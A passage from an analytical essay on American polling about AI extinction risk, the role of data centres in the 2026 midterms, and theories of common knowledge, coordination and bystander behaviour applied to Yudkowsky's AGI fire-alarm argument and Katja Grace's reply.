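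No question in these polls about whether AI could destroy humanity was asked in the same words before and after the summer. SmarterArticles compares Politico's result of 63 per cent with Yahoo's 53 per cent from the year before and says that September's warnings changed the results. But one question was about a "moderate" risk and the other about a likely outcome, so the difference between the results doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

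Differences between polls also explain an apparent sharp drop in optimism. In August 2025, 32 per cent of adults told YouGov (2025) that AI's effects on society would be positive, while only 11 per cent called AI a positive thing in the Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026. YouGov asked about the future and Reuters/Ipsos about the present, and half of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents were unsure or did not answer.

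Questions about whether AI will surpass people don't help either. Our World in Data publishes a series that starts in January 2021 on whether robots will surpass human intelligence, but its March 2026 edition came out before the summer. The Forecasting Research Institute published LEAP's first repeat of an earlier question in June, which was also too early.

### How important AI was to voters

In an NBC News poll in October 2026, 3 per cent of voters named AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). In NBC's exit poll a few weeks later, 23 per cent called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a major factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Data centres were therefore at least a major factor for 56 per cent of voters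 when the question was about data centres specifically, although only 3 per cent chose them when they could name just one issue.

When voters had to choose what drove their vote, only 1 per cent named AI, according to Brent Buchanan, founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal. He said AI was "literally the bottom option" in the firm's post-election poll. But when Cygnal asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, voters put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

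About four in ten voters said the economy was the most important issue and about three in ten said the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). CNN's exit poll produced similar figures, but it is weak evidence about AI because AI was probably not on its list of issues. The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026) lists six issues, from the economy at 39 per cent to crime at 3 per cent, and their shares add up to exactly 100. SmarterArticles makes too much of AI's similar absence from the sixteen worries in a Gallup survey of March 2026, because respondents can't choose an answer that the pollster doesn't offer.

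Voters did act against data centres when they could vote on them directly. On 3 November, the side opposing development won 40 of the 41 local ballot measures about data centres. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or criticised data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped build them.

Opposing a data centre is different from fearing superintelligence, however. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey that asked 1,000 adults to explain their views on local data centres. Environmental harm came up in 28 per cent of the answers, quality of life in 15 per cent, and a broad distrust of AI and its industry in 13 per cent. The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily thinks that wider anxieties about AI still influence how people see data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026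 elections* (2026) offers some support for this view, reporting that voters who saw AI as doing more harm than good opposed having a data centre nearby, while those who thought AI would help society were more open to it.

It is less clear whether the issue changed who won seats. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping the Democrats. In the August survey, opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after allowing for their party, ideology and demographics. But people who already preferred a Democratic candidate may have adopted that candidate's view of data centres. Reason says the issue mattered, but acknowledges that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, so Democrats could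 not easily stand out by opposing them.

### Why a danger can seem real and still rank low

SmarterArticles takes the gap between fear and action as a sign that people don't hold the belief as a conviction. That may be true of many people, since they can tell a pollster they are "somewhat concerned" without committing to anything. But we would also expect sincerely worried people to rank the issue low.

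Suppose Elena rates the importance of AI at 8 out of 10 and the price of food at 9. She would call AI a major factor in her vote but name the economy as her most important issue. If every voter were like her, all of them would call AI a major factor, but none would name it as their most important issue.

AI also gave about 60 per cent of Americans in the AP-NORC poll little reason to prefer one party's candidate, because about four in ten trusted neither party on AI and nearly two in ten trusted both equally. In a poll of 2,064 adults in May, CBS News (2026) found that two-thirds thought government policy certainly or probably would not ensure that AI is used appropriately.

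Everyday experience may also make the danger seem remote. Among the Yahoo respondents who had used chatbots, 85 per cent found them at least somewhat helpful. People can find today's AI useful and still fear what it will become, but they have only read about extinction, so it may feel less immediate than prices, which affect them every week.

### In what sense the public accepts the claim

Most Americans accept that advanced AI could be extremely dangerous, but poll answers are too inconsistent to show that a majority expects it to outcompete people at nearly everything. Support for a measure that would reduce the danger is the kind of acceptance that matters most for whether action will come in time.

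Most people support rules for AI. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Slowing down also has clear majority support. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 per cent thought it would be a good thing and 13 per cent a bad thing. A halt lacks a clear majority, and support for it depends heavily on the alternatives offered. When Politico's poll offered a choice between pausing because AI is "good enough" and continuing because of its benefits, 48 per cent chose to pause and 31 per cent to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30 per cent wanted to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47 per cent preferred to slow down.

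Poll respondents can't adopt the measures themselves, and their answers don't show what legislators believe. When President Trump was asked on 11 September whether he had concerns about extinction, he replied, "No, I don't have any." An international agreement would also need support abroad. SmarterArticles says that British surveys repeatedly find majorities in favour of hard limits on superhuman systems, although only about 300 people joined a London march in February that its organisers called the largest protest ever held about AI safety. The agreement would need China's cooperation too, but American and British polls can't show how people there see the danger.

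The public also has some idea of what people inside AI companies fear. About half of the respondents to the Politico poll believed that AI leaders who warn of human extinction are sincere, while 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing. The published results give much less information about whether worried Americans realise how many others share their worry.

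## Why many people can share a belief and still not act: the theory of common knowledge

Most Americans tell pollsters that advanced AI worries them, and about half of the researchers in the latest ESPAI put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 per cent or more. These people may still do nothing about it. A person who will support a measure only if enough others do needs to know what the others think, and whether they know what she thinks. The theory of common knowledge, which philosophers and economists have developed since the 1960s, explains how a group can share a belief for years without acting on it, and then suddenly act.

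### From what everyone knows to what is common knowledge

A person has private knowledge of a fact when she knows it but doesn't know whether anyone else does. If everyone in a group knows it, it is mutual knowledge. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student arrives for a class knowing that the instructor will be late, but each may think that only she knows. If one of them mentions it aloud, the fact becomes common knowledge. If *E(p)* means "everyone knows *p*", then *E(E(p))* means "everyone knows that everyone knows *p*", and *p* is common knowledge when all of these are true:

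*E(p), E(E(p)), E(E(E(p))), …*

Whether anyone acts can depend on the extra layers. Suppose Cathy and Jennifer have eaten spare ribs and both have sauce on their faces. Each can see the other's face but not her own, so both know that at least one of them is messy. Neither reaches for a napkin, because each thinks she may be clean. Then the cook announces that at least one of them has sauce on her face, and says he will keep ringing a bell until anyone who is messy has wiped the sauce off.

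At the first ring, nobody moves. Cathy reasons that if her own face were clean, Jennifer would have seen no sauce, realised that the cook meant her, and wiped her face. Jennifer didn't, so Cathy must be messy. Jennifer reasons the same way, and at the second ring both of them wipe their faces. With ten messy diners it would take ten rings. The cook told them only what they already knew, but without him they might not have wiped their faces.

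In his 1969 book *Convention*, the philosopher David Lewis explained how people with finite minds can have infinitely many layers of knowledge. They need a public event, such as the cook's announcement, that everyone has reason to believe happened. The event must also give each person reason to believe that everyone else noticed it and that the fact in question is true. If people also know that they reason alike, the further layers follow without anyone having to think them through. Lewis later called the term "common knowledge" unfortunate, because a group can hold a false belief in this way.

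The economist Robert Aumann gave a different definition of common knowledge in 1976, based on the situations that each person cannot tell apart. Before the announcement, Cathy can't rule out that only Jennifer is messy. If only Jennifer were messy, Jennifer couldn't rule out that nobody was. This chain of doubts ends in a situation where "at least one of us is messy" is false, so the statement is not common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge only if no such chain, however long, leads to a situation where it is false. The cook's announcement breaks the chain by ruling out the case where both faces are clean.

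### A game in which nobody wants to act alone

The diners had nothing to lose by wiping their faces. Suppose two engineers, Lizzi and Joanna, both know that a machine in their factory is dangerous. If both complain, the manager will repair it. If only one complains, he will ignore her and cut her bonus. In each cell of the table, the first number is Lizzi's payoff and the second is Joanna's.

| | Joanna complains | Joanna waits |
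|---|---|---|
| **Lizzi complains** | 2, 2 | −3, 0 |
| **Lizzi waits** | 0, −3 | 0, 0 |

If both complain, neither would do better by waiting. If both wait, neither would do better by complaining alone. Let *q* be the probability, in Lizzi's view, that Joanna will complain. Lizzi gains from complaining only if

*2q − 3(1 − q) > 0, or q > 0.6.*

More evidence about the machine would not help Lizzi, since she is already certain that it is dangerous. She needs to be at least 60 per cent confident that Joanna will take part, and Joanna needs the same confidence in her. To estimate what Joanna will do, Lizzi has to consider what Joanna thinks Lizzi will do, and so on. In *Rational Ritual*, the game theorist Chwe (2001) calls this a coordination problem, meaning that each person wants to take part only if others do.

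### Why any number of confirmations may not be enough

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein 1989) showed that emails between Lizzi and Joanna can fail to solve the problem even if dozens arrive. The version below keeps the engineers' payoffs and takes its names and starting probabilities from the encyclopedia's supplement, *Rubinstein's Proof*.

At first there is a 51 per cent chance that the machine is safe, in which case complaining lowers an engineer's payoff by 3, whatever the other engineer does. If it is dangerous, Lizzi finds out and her computer automatically emails Joanna. Each computer then confirms every message it receives, including confirmations. Each message has a 1 per cent chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one is lost. Each engineer sees only how many messages her own computer has sent.

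If Joanna receives no email, she waits, because the machine is about 99 per cent likely to be safe. The other possibility is that the machine is dangerous and the first email got lost, which had a chance of about half a per cent (0.49 × 0.01).

Suppose instead that Lizzi knows of the danger but has received no confirmation. Either her email got lost or Joanna's reply did. A reply can get lost only if the email arrived, so the email is slightly more likely to have got lost (50.25 per cent). In that case Joanna has heard nothing and will wait. Lizzi can therefore be at most 49.75 per cent confident that Joanna will complain. She needs to be 60 per cent confident, so she waits too.

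If Joanna has received one email but no answer to her reply, the odds are the same. Her reply probably got lost, in which case Lizzi has no confirmation and will wait, so Joanna waits too. Lizzi must therefore also wait if she has received just one confirmation, and the same reasoning applies to every later message. After fifty confirmations, both engineers know that the machine is dangerous, and each knows that the other knows, through dozens of layers, but neither complains.

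The result depends on how much they stand to lose. If each would lose only 1 by complaining alone, each would need just over 33 per cent confidence, and they could both complain once the first email had arrived. Real people also rarely follow this reasoning beyond a few steps, so most pairs would probably act after two or three confirmations. But *Faulty Communication* finds that the problem can persist with more players and more realistic timing of messages. If Lizzi and Joanna heard the news in the same room, no last message could go missing. In one experiment, reported in *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, more people risked working together after a loudspeaker announcement than after private messages.

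### How one person can stop a crowd

People in larger groups often wait for a certain number of others to act before they act themselves. The sociologist Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, called this number a person's threshold. He imagined 100 people in a square who might start a riot. One has a threshold of 0, one of 1, one of 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

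If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first rioter still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second, so the riot ends there. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter expected newspapers to describe the full riot as the work of a radical crowd and the broken window as the work of one troublemaker among solid citizens, although the two crowds were almost identical.

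More generally, let *r(t)* be the share of the crowd that has joined by time *t*, and *F(x)* the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower. Then

*r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),*

and the riot stops growing when *F(r) = r*. Large jumps don't require such a neat row of thresholds. Suppose that the thresholds in a large crowd follow a bell curve with an average of 25 per cent. If their standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary, is 12 percentage points, the equation gives a riot that stops at about 4 per cent of the crowd. If it is 13 points, nearly everyone joins.

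Polls about AI are a poor guide to when people will act. Suppose every member of a parliament favours strict limits on AI, but most will vote for them only after seeing a certain number of colleagues show support. A survey could show how many members favour the limits, and even how many colleagues they would wait for on average, without showing whether the first supporter would end up alone or with a majority. To predict that, a forecaster would need to know how many members would go first and how many colleagues each of the others would wait for. The outcome is also weak evidence of what members thought beforehand, because the limits could fail to gain open support even if every member saw the danger.

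But Granovetter's example makes collective action look more fragile than it probably is. He assumed that everyone acts exactly when the crowd reaches their threshold, whereas Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let people act somewhat randomly. In one version, people deviated from their thresholds about 3 per cent of the time on average. Occasionally someone joined too early and filled a gap that would have stopped the others. Most of the unpredictability disappeared, and action sometimes began in groups where nobody had a threshold of 0. These effects were stronger in larger groups, so one cautious person is more likely to block a committee of ten than a movement of millions. These results come from models, however, and nobody seems to have measured the thresholds of the people who would decide on AI.

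### People who hide what they think

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Kuran (1989) explains why people may wait for others before saying what they already believe. In his model of revolutions, each person publicly supports either the government or the opposition. She considers her reputation, which gains more if the side she chooses has many supporters, and how uncomfortable it would be to say something she doesn't believe. She ignores her effect on who wins, because one person's support makes almost no difference. Kuran calls it preference falsification when someone publicly expresses a preference that differs from their private one.

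The same reasoning could apply to an official who thinks AI needs urgent restrictions but fears looking foolish. Let *s* be the share of her colleagues who have publicly called for them. Suppose that speaking out is worth 10*s* to her reputation, staying silent is worth 10(1 − *s*), and hiding her opinion costs her 4 in self-respect. She speaks out when

*10s > 10(1 − s) − 4, or s > 0.3.*

She therefore waits until more than 30 per cent of her colleagues have spoken. An official who finds silence twice as uncomfortable waits for just over 10 per cent, and one who doesn't mind it waits for more than half. These are thresholds like Granovetter's, so an event that persuades a few officials to speak could lead most of the ministry to do so.

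Kuran's main evidence is that several revolutions surprised even people who had every reason to see them coming. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fell, a CIA study found his position very secure. The revolution's leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, privately had doubts about its success. In December 1978, a month before the Shah fled, Khomeini's aides were still looking for a country that would take Khomeini when his French visa expired in April. Kuran told Persuasion, an online magazine, that such changes would be easy to foresee if people's preferences were written on their foreheads. After a revolution, people reveal grievances they had hidden, so historians can easily make it seem inevitable.

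Kuran limited himself to revolutions that came as a surprise, so his cases can't show how often hidden opposition leads to revolution. Some of the surprises may also be exaggerated. *Now out of Never* (1991) applies his theory to the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, but Slantchev and Matush (2019) argue that some people did foresee those revolutions. Also, some people who change sides aren't revealing a view they had hidden. Many of the Shah's supporters joined Khomeini when he looked likely to win. If officials suddenly began to call AI dangerous, it would be hard to tell how many had thought so all along.

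When people hide their opinions, others misjudge them, which can lead to pluralistic ignorance. Chwe cites a 1972 survey in which 15 per cent of white Americans favoured racial segregation, but 72 per cent thought that most whites in their area did. Such a mistake can sustain itself. If officials at a meeting are all worried about AI but say nothing, each knows that she is silent because she is afraid of looking foolish, but she takes her colleagues' silence to mean that they are calm. Speaking up then seems more foolish the longer everyone stays silent.

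AI researchers sometimes misjudge one another. The *NLP Community Metasurvey* (Michael et al., 2022) asked about 480 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, to predict their colleagues' answers. On a range of issues, their predictions did not match the actual answers. But the survey covered only one branch of AI and is four years old, so it can't show whether researchers across the field now misjudge how worried their colleagues are. AI Impacts' published survey results should correct the worst misjudgements among researchers who read them.

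### Why it matters that an event is public

A researcher who reads the AI Impacts results on her own learns what her colleagues think, but not whether they have read the results too. Chwe argues that ceremonies, rallies and mass broadcasts matter because they inform people and also show each person that others have received the same information.

One of his examples is the price of bread in Egypt, which the government had held constant for years. When President Sadat tried to raise it in 1977, people rioted. Later the government made the loaves gradually smaller and quietly replaced some of the wheat flour with cheaper corn flour. People could notice that their own loaves had shrunk, but they couldn't tell how many others had noticed, and they didn't all learn of it on the same day.

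AI could cause harm that everyone knows others have seen, or harm that people notice separately. If an AI system stopped every train in a country on a Monday morning, every passenger would know that millions of others knew about it too. If firms replaced a few employees at a time, each office might notice only its own losses. People might then complain less about the gradual change, even if it did more harm.

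Publicity also helps explain why people sign open letters. Chwe compares emailing a group by carbon copy, where everyone can see who else received the message, with using a blind carbon copy, where nobody can. A letter with a public list of names, such as *Pacing the Frontier*, works like a carbon copy.

### A company that would slow down only if its rivals did

*Pacing the Frontier* describes intense competitive pressure on AI companies not to slow down alone. Whether common knowledge would help depends on what each company would do if its rival slowed down.

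Suppose two companies each get 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. A company that slows down while its rival races gets 0. If racing ahead of a slower rival is worth only 2, each company prefers to slow down when the other does (3 > 2). Their problem is then the same as Lizzi and Joanna's. A public promise could solve it, provided each company could check what the other was doing in its data centres.

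If racing ahead is worth 4, each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does (4 > 3 and 1 > 0). Both would still prefer that both slow down, but a joint announcement would not bring this about, because each would expect the other to break its promise. This is a free-rider problem. Chwe notes that solving one requires changing people's incentives, for example through legal penalties or repeated dealings in which those who cheat lose the other side's cooperation later.

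The philosopher David Hume described a similar case in 1740. Two farmers need each other's help with harvests that ripen at different times. The farmer with the later harvest expects that her neighbour will have no reason to return her help once he has had it. So she doesn't help him, and both lose much of their corn. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this happens even though the farmers understand the situation perfectly. They fail to cooperate because each can predict what the other will do.

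It is hard to know which problem the AI companies face. A chief executive who says "we would slow down if the others did" may be describing a coordination problem, but an executive who intended to race ahead could say the same thing. The problem could also change over time. If a six-month lead came to mean permanent market dominance, the value of racing ahead might rise from 2 to 4 even if no one changed their mind about the danger.

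### When common knowledge is unnecessary or not enough

A government can sometimes act without common knowledge. A minister who can legally halt the training of a model needs to believe that the model is dangerous, but she doesn't need citizens to know what other citizens think. The threat of a fine gives each company a reason to comply, whatever it expects its rivals to do. Chwe points out that authority partly depends on coordination, since people are more willing to support a ruler the more others do. But a stable state already has that support and doesn't have to rebuild it for every order.

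An institution can also make up for missing layers of knowledge. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) varies Rubinstein's game by adding a mediator who informs both players in the same way. If messages rarely fail, the players can act together with mutual knowledge alone. An international agency that informed governments about dangerous models might help in a similar way.

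But a minister without the necessary powers needs a majority in parliament, whose members may be waiting for one another to act. An order in one country also does not bind companies in another. In both cases the problem of common knowledge returns, but among a few hundred legislators or a handful of governments rather than the whole public.

Even when everyone knows that everyone sees a danger, they may disagree about the remedy. Chwe mentions that many Ghanaians would like a common indigenous national language but disagree about which one. Americans who worry about AI are similarly divided between slowing it down and stopping it. Such disagreement doesn't always prevent action, because people may accept an arrangement they dislike rather than have none. Someone who wants a complete halt might support a slowdown that has a chance of passing. A company whose income depends on its next model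 might oppose both, even if its leaders understand the danger well.

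## The fire-alarm argument and the experiments that test it

The cook announced something the two diners already knew, which freed them to wipe their faces. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that no development in AI will similarly free people to act on AGI, so those who wait for one will wait too long. Experiments confirm that groups often react slowly to ambiguous danger, but give less support to his claim that nothing short of AGI will change this.

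### Why Yudkowsky expects no alarm

Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm works by making it common knowledge that leaving is acceptable, so nobody has to worry about looking foolish. He doubts the common assumption that it works by alerting people to a fire, because most alarms are false and smoke coming from under a door is better evidence. Yet people who hesitate over the smoke will leave when the alarm rings.

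Yudkowsky argues that AI will produce only smoke, because people can always interpret an achievement in two ways. The victory of IBM's Deep Blue over the world chess champion in 1997 might have meant that AI was close to general intelligence, or that chess required less intelligence than people had thought. Yudkowsky thinks the second interpretation is mostly correct. He expects this ambiguity to recur, because the first impressive tasks that machines master will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated.

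Prominent researchers had said they would believe AGI was near if they could see how to build it with current tools, if their own work no longer felt difficult, or if a machine's intelligence impressed them in conversation. Yudkowsky replied that a machine that impressed them in this way would already be an AGI, and that their work would never feel easy because companies pay leading engineers to do whatever is still hard.

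People who plan to act when the alarm rings will never act if no alarm is coming. Yudkowsky, borrowing a comparison from Stuart Russell, says that if astronomers saw an alien spaceship that would land in thirty years, governments would start preparing immediately, or at least work out which preparations could wait and for how long. In his view, people who postpone work on AI safety without such a schedule are just procrastinating. He had noticed that supporters of his institute who planned to donate "next year" often had the same plan a year later.

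### Surprise and embarrassment

Yudkowsky gives two separate reasons why people would act late. They can't tell how close AGI is, and they are afraid of looking foolish.

His evidence about forecasting comes from history. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. The timing of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed project knows, so if it surprises even that project's leaders, outsiders have little chance of predicting it.

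Yudkowsky chose these examples because the forecasts were wrong, and he acknowledges that people who said "fifty years" were sometimes right. Fermi also gave a 10 per cent chance of success, which would have been enough reason for a government to prepare. Experts who are surprised by a breakthrough can therefore still have given a useful warning.

He also describes asking a panel of famous AI researchers, most of whom thought AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One said AI would not score 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, which test whether a machine can work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. Within months a system reached about 70 per cent. Language models passed 90 per cent in 2019, so the panellist was probably right about the two years, but not by much.

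Yudkowsky suggests a thought experiment to test whether embarrassment is holding someone back. Suppose Farid, an official, thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of AGI within ten years but feels too uncertain to support a strict law. He should imagine that everyone else gives the same probability and agrees that the law is the right response. If he would then support it without hesitation, uncertainty about the date can't have been the reason for his reluctance. But everyone's agreement would also be evidence that the law was good, so Farid might change his mind without ever having been embarrassed.

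Each problem needs a different remedy. Better forecasts would help officials who don't know how close AGI is, but would do little for those who know and are afraid to say so.

### The smoke-filled room

Yudkowsky's main evidence about embarrassment is an experiment that Latane and Darley (1968) describe in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*. They piped smoke through a vent into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Some students were alone, some sat with two actors told to ignore the smoke, and others sat in groups of three real participants.

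| People in the room | Result |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 75% of students reported the smoke |
| One student and two passive actors | 10% of students reported it |
| Three students | In 38% of groups, at least one student reported it |

If each student in a group of three had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, and had decided independently, someone would have reported it in about 98 per cent of groups (1 − 0.25³ ≈ 0.98). Someone reported it in only three of the eight groups. According to a textbook from CNM, a college in New Mexico, no one in the other five did, even after the smoke had filled the room. Eight groups is a small sample, but the difference is much too large to be due to chance.

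It is less clear that the students were embarrassed. Latane and Darley thought it more likely that each student saw the others looking calm and concluded that the smoke was harmless. Students who hadn't reported the smoke said afterwards that they hadn't thought it was a fire. Some may have been unwilling to admit that they were afraid of looking silly. But if they were telling the truth, they weren't hiding a belief, whereas AI researchers are said to privately expect something they don't say. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a group can fail to recognise a danger than that it will ignore one that all its members recognise.

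### When bystanders do act

Later research confirms that people are less likely to help when others are present, but the effect is usually modest. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation on average. The effect was weaker in dangerous situations, among people who knew each other, and when the other bystanders were real participants rather than passive actors.

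The Psychologist describes an experiment in which participants could help a woman when a man became violent. When the man was small, 50 per cent of those who were alone went to help, compared with 6 per cent of those who had company. When he was large, 44 per cent of those who were alone and 40 per cent of those who had company went to help. Fischer and his co-authors suggest that people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and more clearly, which makes them more likely to act.

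Philpot (2020) points out that even if each person is less likely to help in a group, we can't infer from this how likely it is that at least one person will. Suppose a lone witness has a 50 per cent chance of helping, and each of ten witnesses has a 10 per cent chance. If the ten decide independently, the chance that at least one helps is about 65 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites a study of security-camera footage from the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom, in which someone intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts.

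These results suggest that people would respond better to an obvious AI disaster than to rising test scores, which are more like smoke. But one student can report smoke for the whole room, while stopping companies in several countries from racing takes many participants, so it can fail even if someone is always brave enough to go first.

### Katja Grace's reply

Grace (2021), who leads the AI Impacts surveys, agrees with about half of Yudkowsky's argument but thinks he is wrong about how fire alarms work and how much it matters that AGI has none. People often ignore real alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, participants sitting with actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was also ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, but moved quickly once someone in a vest told them to go. A 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester killed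 ten people, all in the restaurant. An evacuation expert said customers who had paid for their meals could hear the alarms and see the smoke, but thought they had time to finish eating. Grace is unsure how well supported that explanation is.

People know that others sometimes ignore alarms, so hearing one can't make it common knowledge that leaving is acceptable. Grace suggests that alarms work in more ordinary ways. They wake people who are asleep and make an unbearable noise, and in a university dormitory, anyone who stays inside may get into trouble with the authorities. They also let a cautious person justify leaving by citing something other than her own fear. A new AI model or a survey of researchers can help a worried official in the same way, even if half of her colleagues are unmoved.

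Grace expects concern to build gradually rather than in response to a single alarm. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another thinks it might be smoke, and a third gets up to look. The first person to leave makes it easier for the next, much as each of Granovetter's rioters encourages another to join. Her examples of concern that grew without an alarm include the ozone hole, climate change, Covid-19 and recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genetic material from different organisms. A few scientists worried about some of the recombinant DNA experiments, and their concerns led to the Asilomar conference of 1975, although some of their colleagues opposed them until the end.

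Grace also argues that fear of looking frightened is only one possible cause of delay. In another experiment by Latane and Darley, participants heard someone in a different room apparently having a seizure. Those who thought they were the only listener were more likely to help than those who thought four others could hear, and on average responded in less than a third of the time. The other listeners could not see how anyone responded, so embarrassment is a poor explanation. FORRT's *Bystander Effect*, an open textbook chapter, describes another explanation called diffusion of responsibility, in which each person assumes that someone else will intervene.

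Grace adds that walking out of a room can feel like a bid to lead the group, which is painful if nobody follows. Groups may also sometimes be right to stay calmer than individuals, since they have more evidence between them. The right policy depends on why people fail to act. If officials delay because each thinks AI is another ministry's job, making fear more respectable won't help, though putting one ministry in charge might.

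People could also build an alarm for AI, as they did for fires. Grace proposes choosing measurable results in advance, agreeing on what to do when AI reaches them, and giving someone the authority to insist on that response. An official who writes such a rule years ahead doesn't have to look frightened when it takes effect. This is a good answer to the complaint that no natural sign will be clear enough. But companies and governments would have to agree on the rule before they felt much urgency, and then keep to it after stopping had become expensive.

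In a footnote, Grace says she is more worried about AI than most people and suspects that collective action will come too late. So she disagrees with Yudkowsky mainly about why people would act too late and what would help.

### Whether people act early enough

Critics of Grace's reply accept that natural alarms are rare, but see this as bad news. They argue that people seldom coordinate effectively before a disaster unless someone has built a way to create common knowledge. For example, Covid-19 spread around the world, engineers' warnings did not stop the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, and the climate is still warming.

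Neither side's examples show how often people act early. Disasters are easier to remember than dangers that people prevented, so a list drawn from memory will contain too many failures. Grace's list has a different bias, because she looked for dangers that people had taken seriously. A fair test would start with dangers that experts identified at some past date, then count how often people dealt with them in time.

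The two sides also judge the response to a threat differently. Grace's examples show that people can become concerned without an alarm, but her critics ask whether those people did enough. Climate change has caused widespread concern but so far not enough action. For AI, whether people do enough matters more, since widespread concern won't help if they act only after it's too late to intervene. AI is also less familiar than fire, since most people have seen a fire and practised leaving a building, but nobody has seen a superintelligence or practised responding to one.

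### A loudspeaker and a mistaken majority

In the smoke-filled room, it is hard to separate people's doubts about the danger from their reluctance to act on it. Thomas and colleagues (2014) avoided this problem in their loudspeaker experiment. Participants played a butcher or a baker, who could work alone for a guaranteed profit or try to work with a partner for a higher one. They would get the higher profit only if the partner also chose to work together.

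All the participants knew about the higher profit, but what they knew about their partners' knowledge varied. Few took the risk when they didn't know whether their partner had heard about the profit. More did when a messenger had told them that their partner knew, and most did when a loudspeaker had announced it to both. This supports Yudkowsky's view that publicity can change behaviour even when people already know the facts. But the announcement made clear what the participants could gain, whereas two people who hear the same news about AI may disagree about what it means.

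People may also fail to act because they misjudge what others want. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022), in *Americans experience a false social reality*, asked 6,119 Americans about climate policies, such as a carbon tax, and how many other Americans supported them. Actual support ranged from 66 to 80 per cent, but the average guess was between 37 and 43 per cent.

If Americans misjudge opinion about AI as badly as they misjudge opinion about climate change, a politician might keep quiet about a restriction that most of her voters want. There is little direct evidence on this, since the 2022 survey of language researchers did not cover the public. Climate opinion is not a reliable substitute, because Americans have argued about climate change along party lines for decades, and AI is a newer issue.

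### A danger whose position nobody knows

Even people who all recognise a danger, and know that the others do, may fail to prevent it if they don't know how much prevention is enough. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this in *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012). Groups of ten players could make pledges and then contribute money to avoid a catastrophe that would cost all of them. When the players knew how much the group needed to contribute, they nearly always avoided the catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when they didn't know this amount, whereas uncertainty about how much damage the catastrophe would do made little difference.

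A simplified version shows why. Suppose each player will lose €15 if the group contributes too little, and each unit of prevention costs its buyer €1. If everyone knows that the group needs 150 units, and it has 149, the player who buys the last unit spends €1 to avoid losing €15.

Now suppose the required amount is equally likely to be anything from 100 to 200 units. Within that range, each extra unit reduces the chance of catastrophe by about one percentage point. A unit is worth €1.50 to the ten players together but only €0.15 (0.01 × €15) to the player who buys it, so she keeps her money, even though they would all be better off if everyone bought more.

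AI resembles the uncertain version, because nobody knows which advance would make it impossible for people to stay in control. A company might accept that some level of capability is too dangerous and still see little benefit in stopping one model earlier. If so, even a perfect alarm that the danger exists would not solve the problem. Better measurements could help. When Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range of possible thresholds in a 2014 follow-up, groups often succeeded once the range was small enough. But their players were risking modest sums in a laboratory, and no government could force them to contribute.

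### Whether arguments and expert opinion change minds

One way to correct mistaken beliefs about expert opinion is to tell people what experts think. The best evidence again concerns climate change. Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) told people in 27 countries that nearly all climate scientists agree that humans are causing it. Among the study's 10,527 participants, the message made estimates of scientific agreement considerably more accurate. But it only slightly increased belief in climate change and worry about it, and had no clear direct effect on support for public action.

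A similar message about AI would probably be less persuasive because AI researchers disagree widely about the risk. An honest summary of their estimates might alarm some people and reassure others.

The Harvard event in March 2026 tested the effect of arguments instead. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised objections. Before and after the event, the audience estimated the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded.

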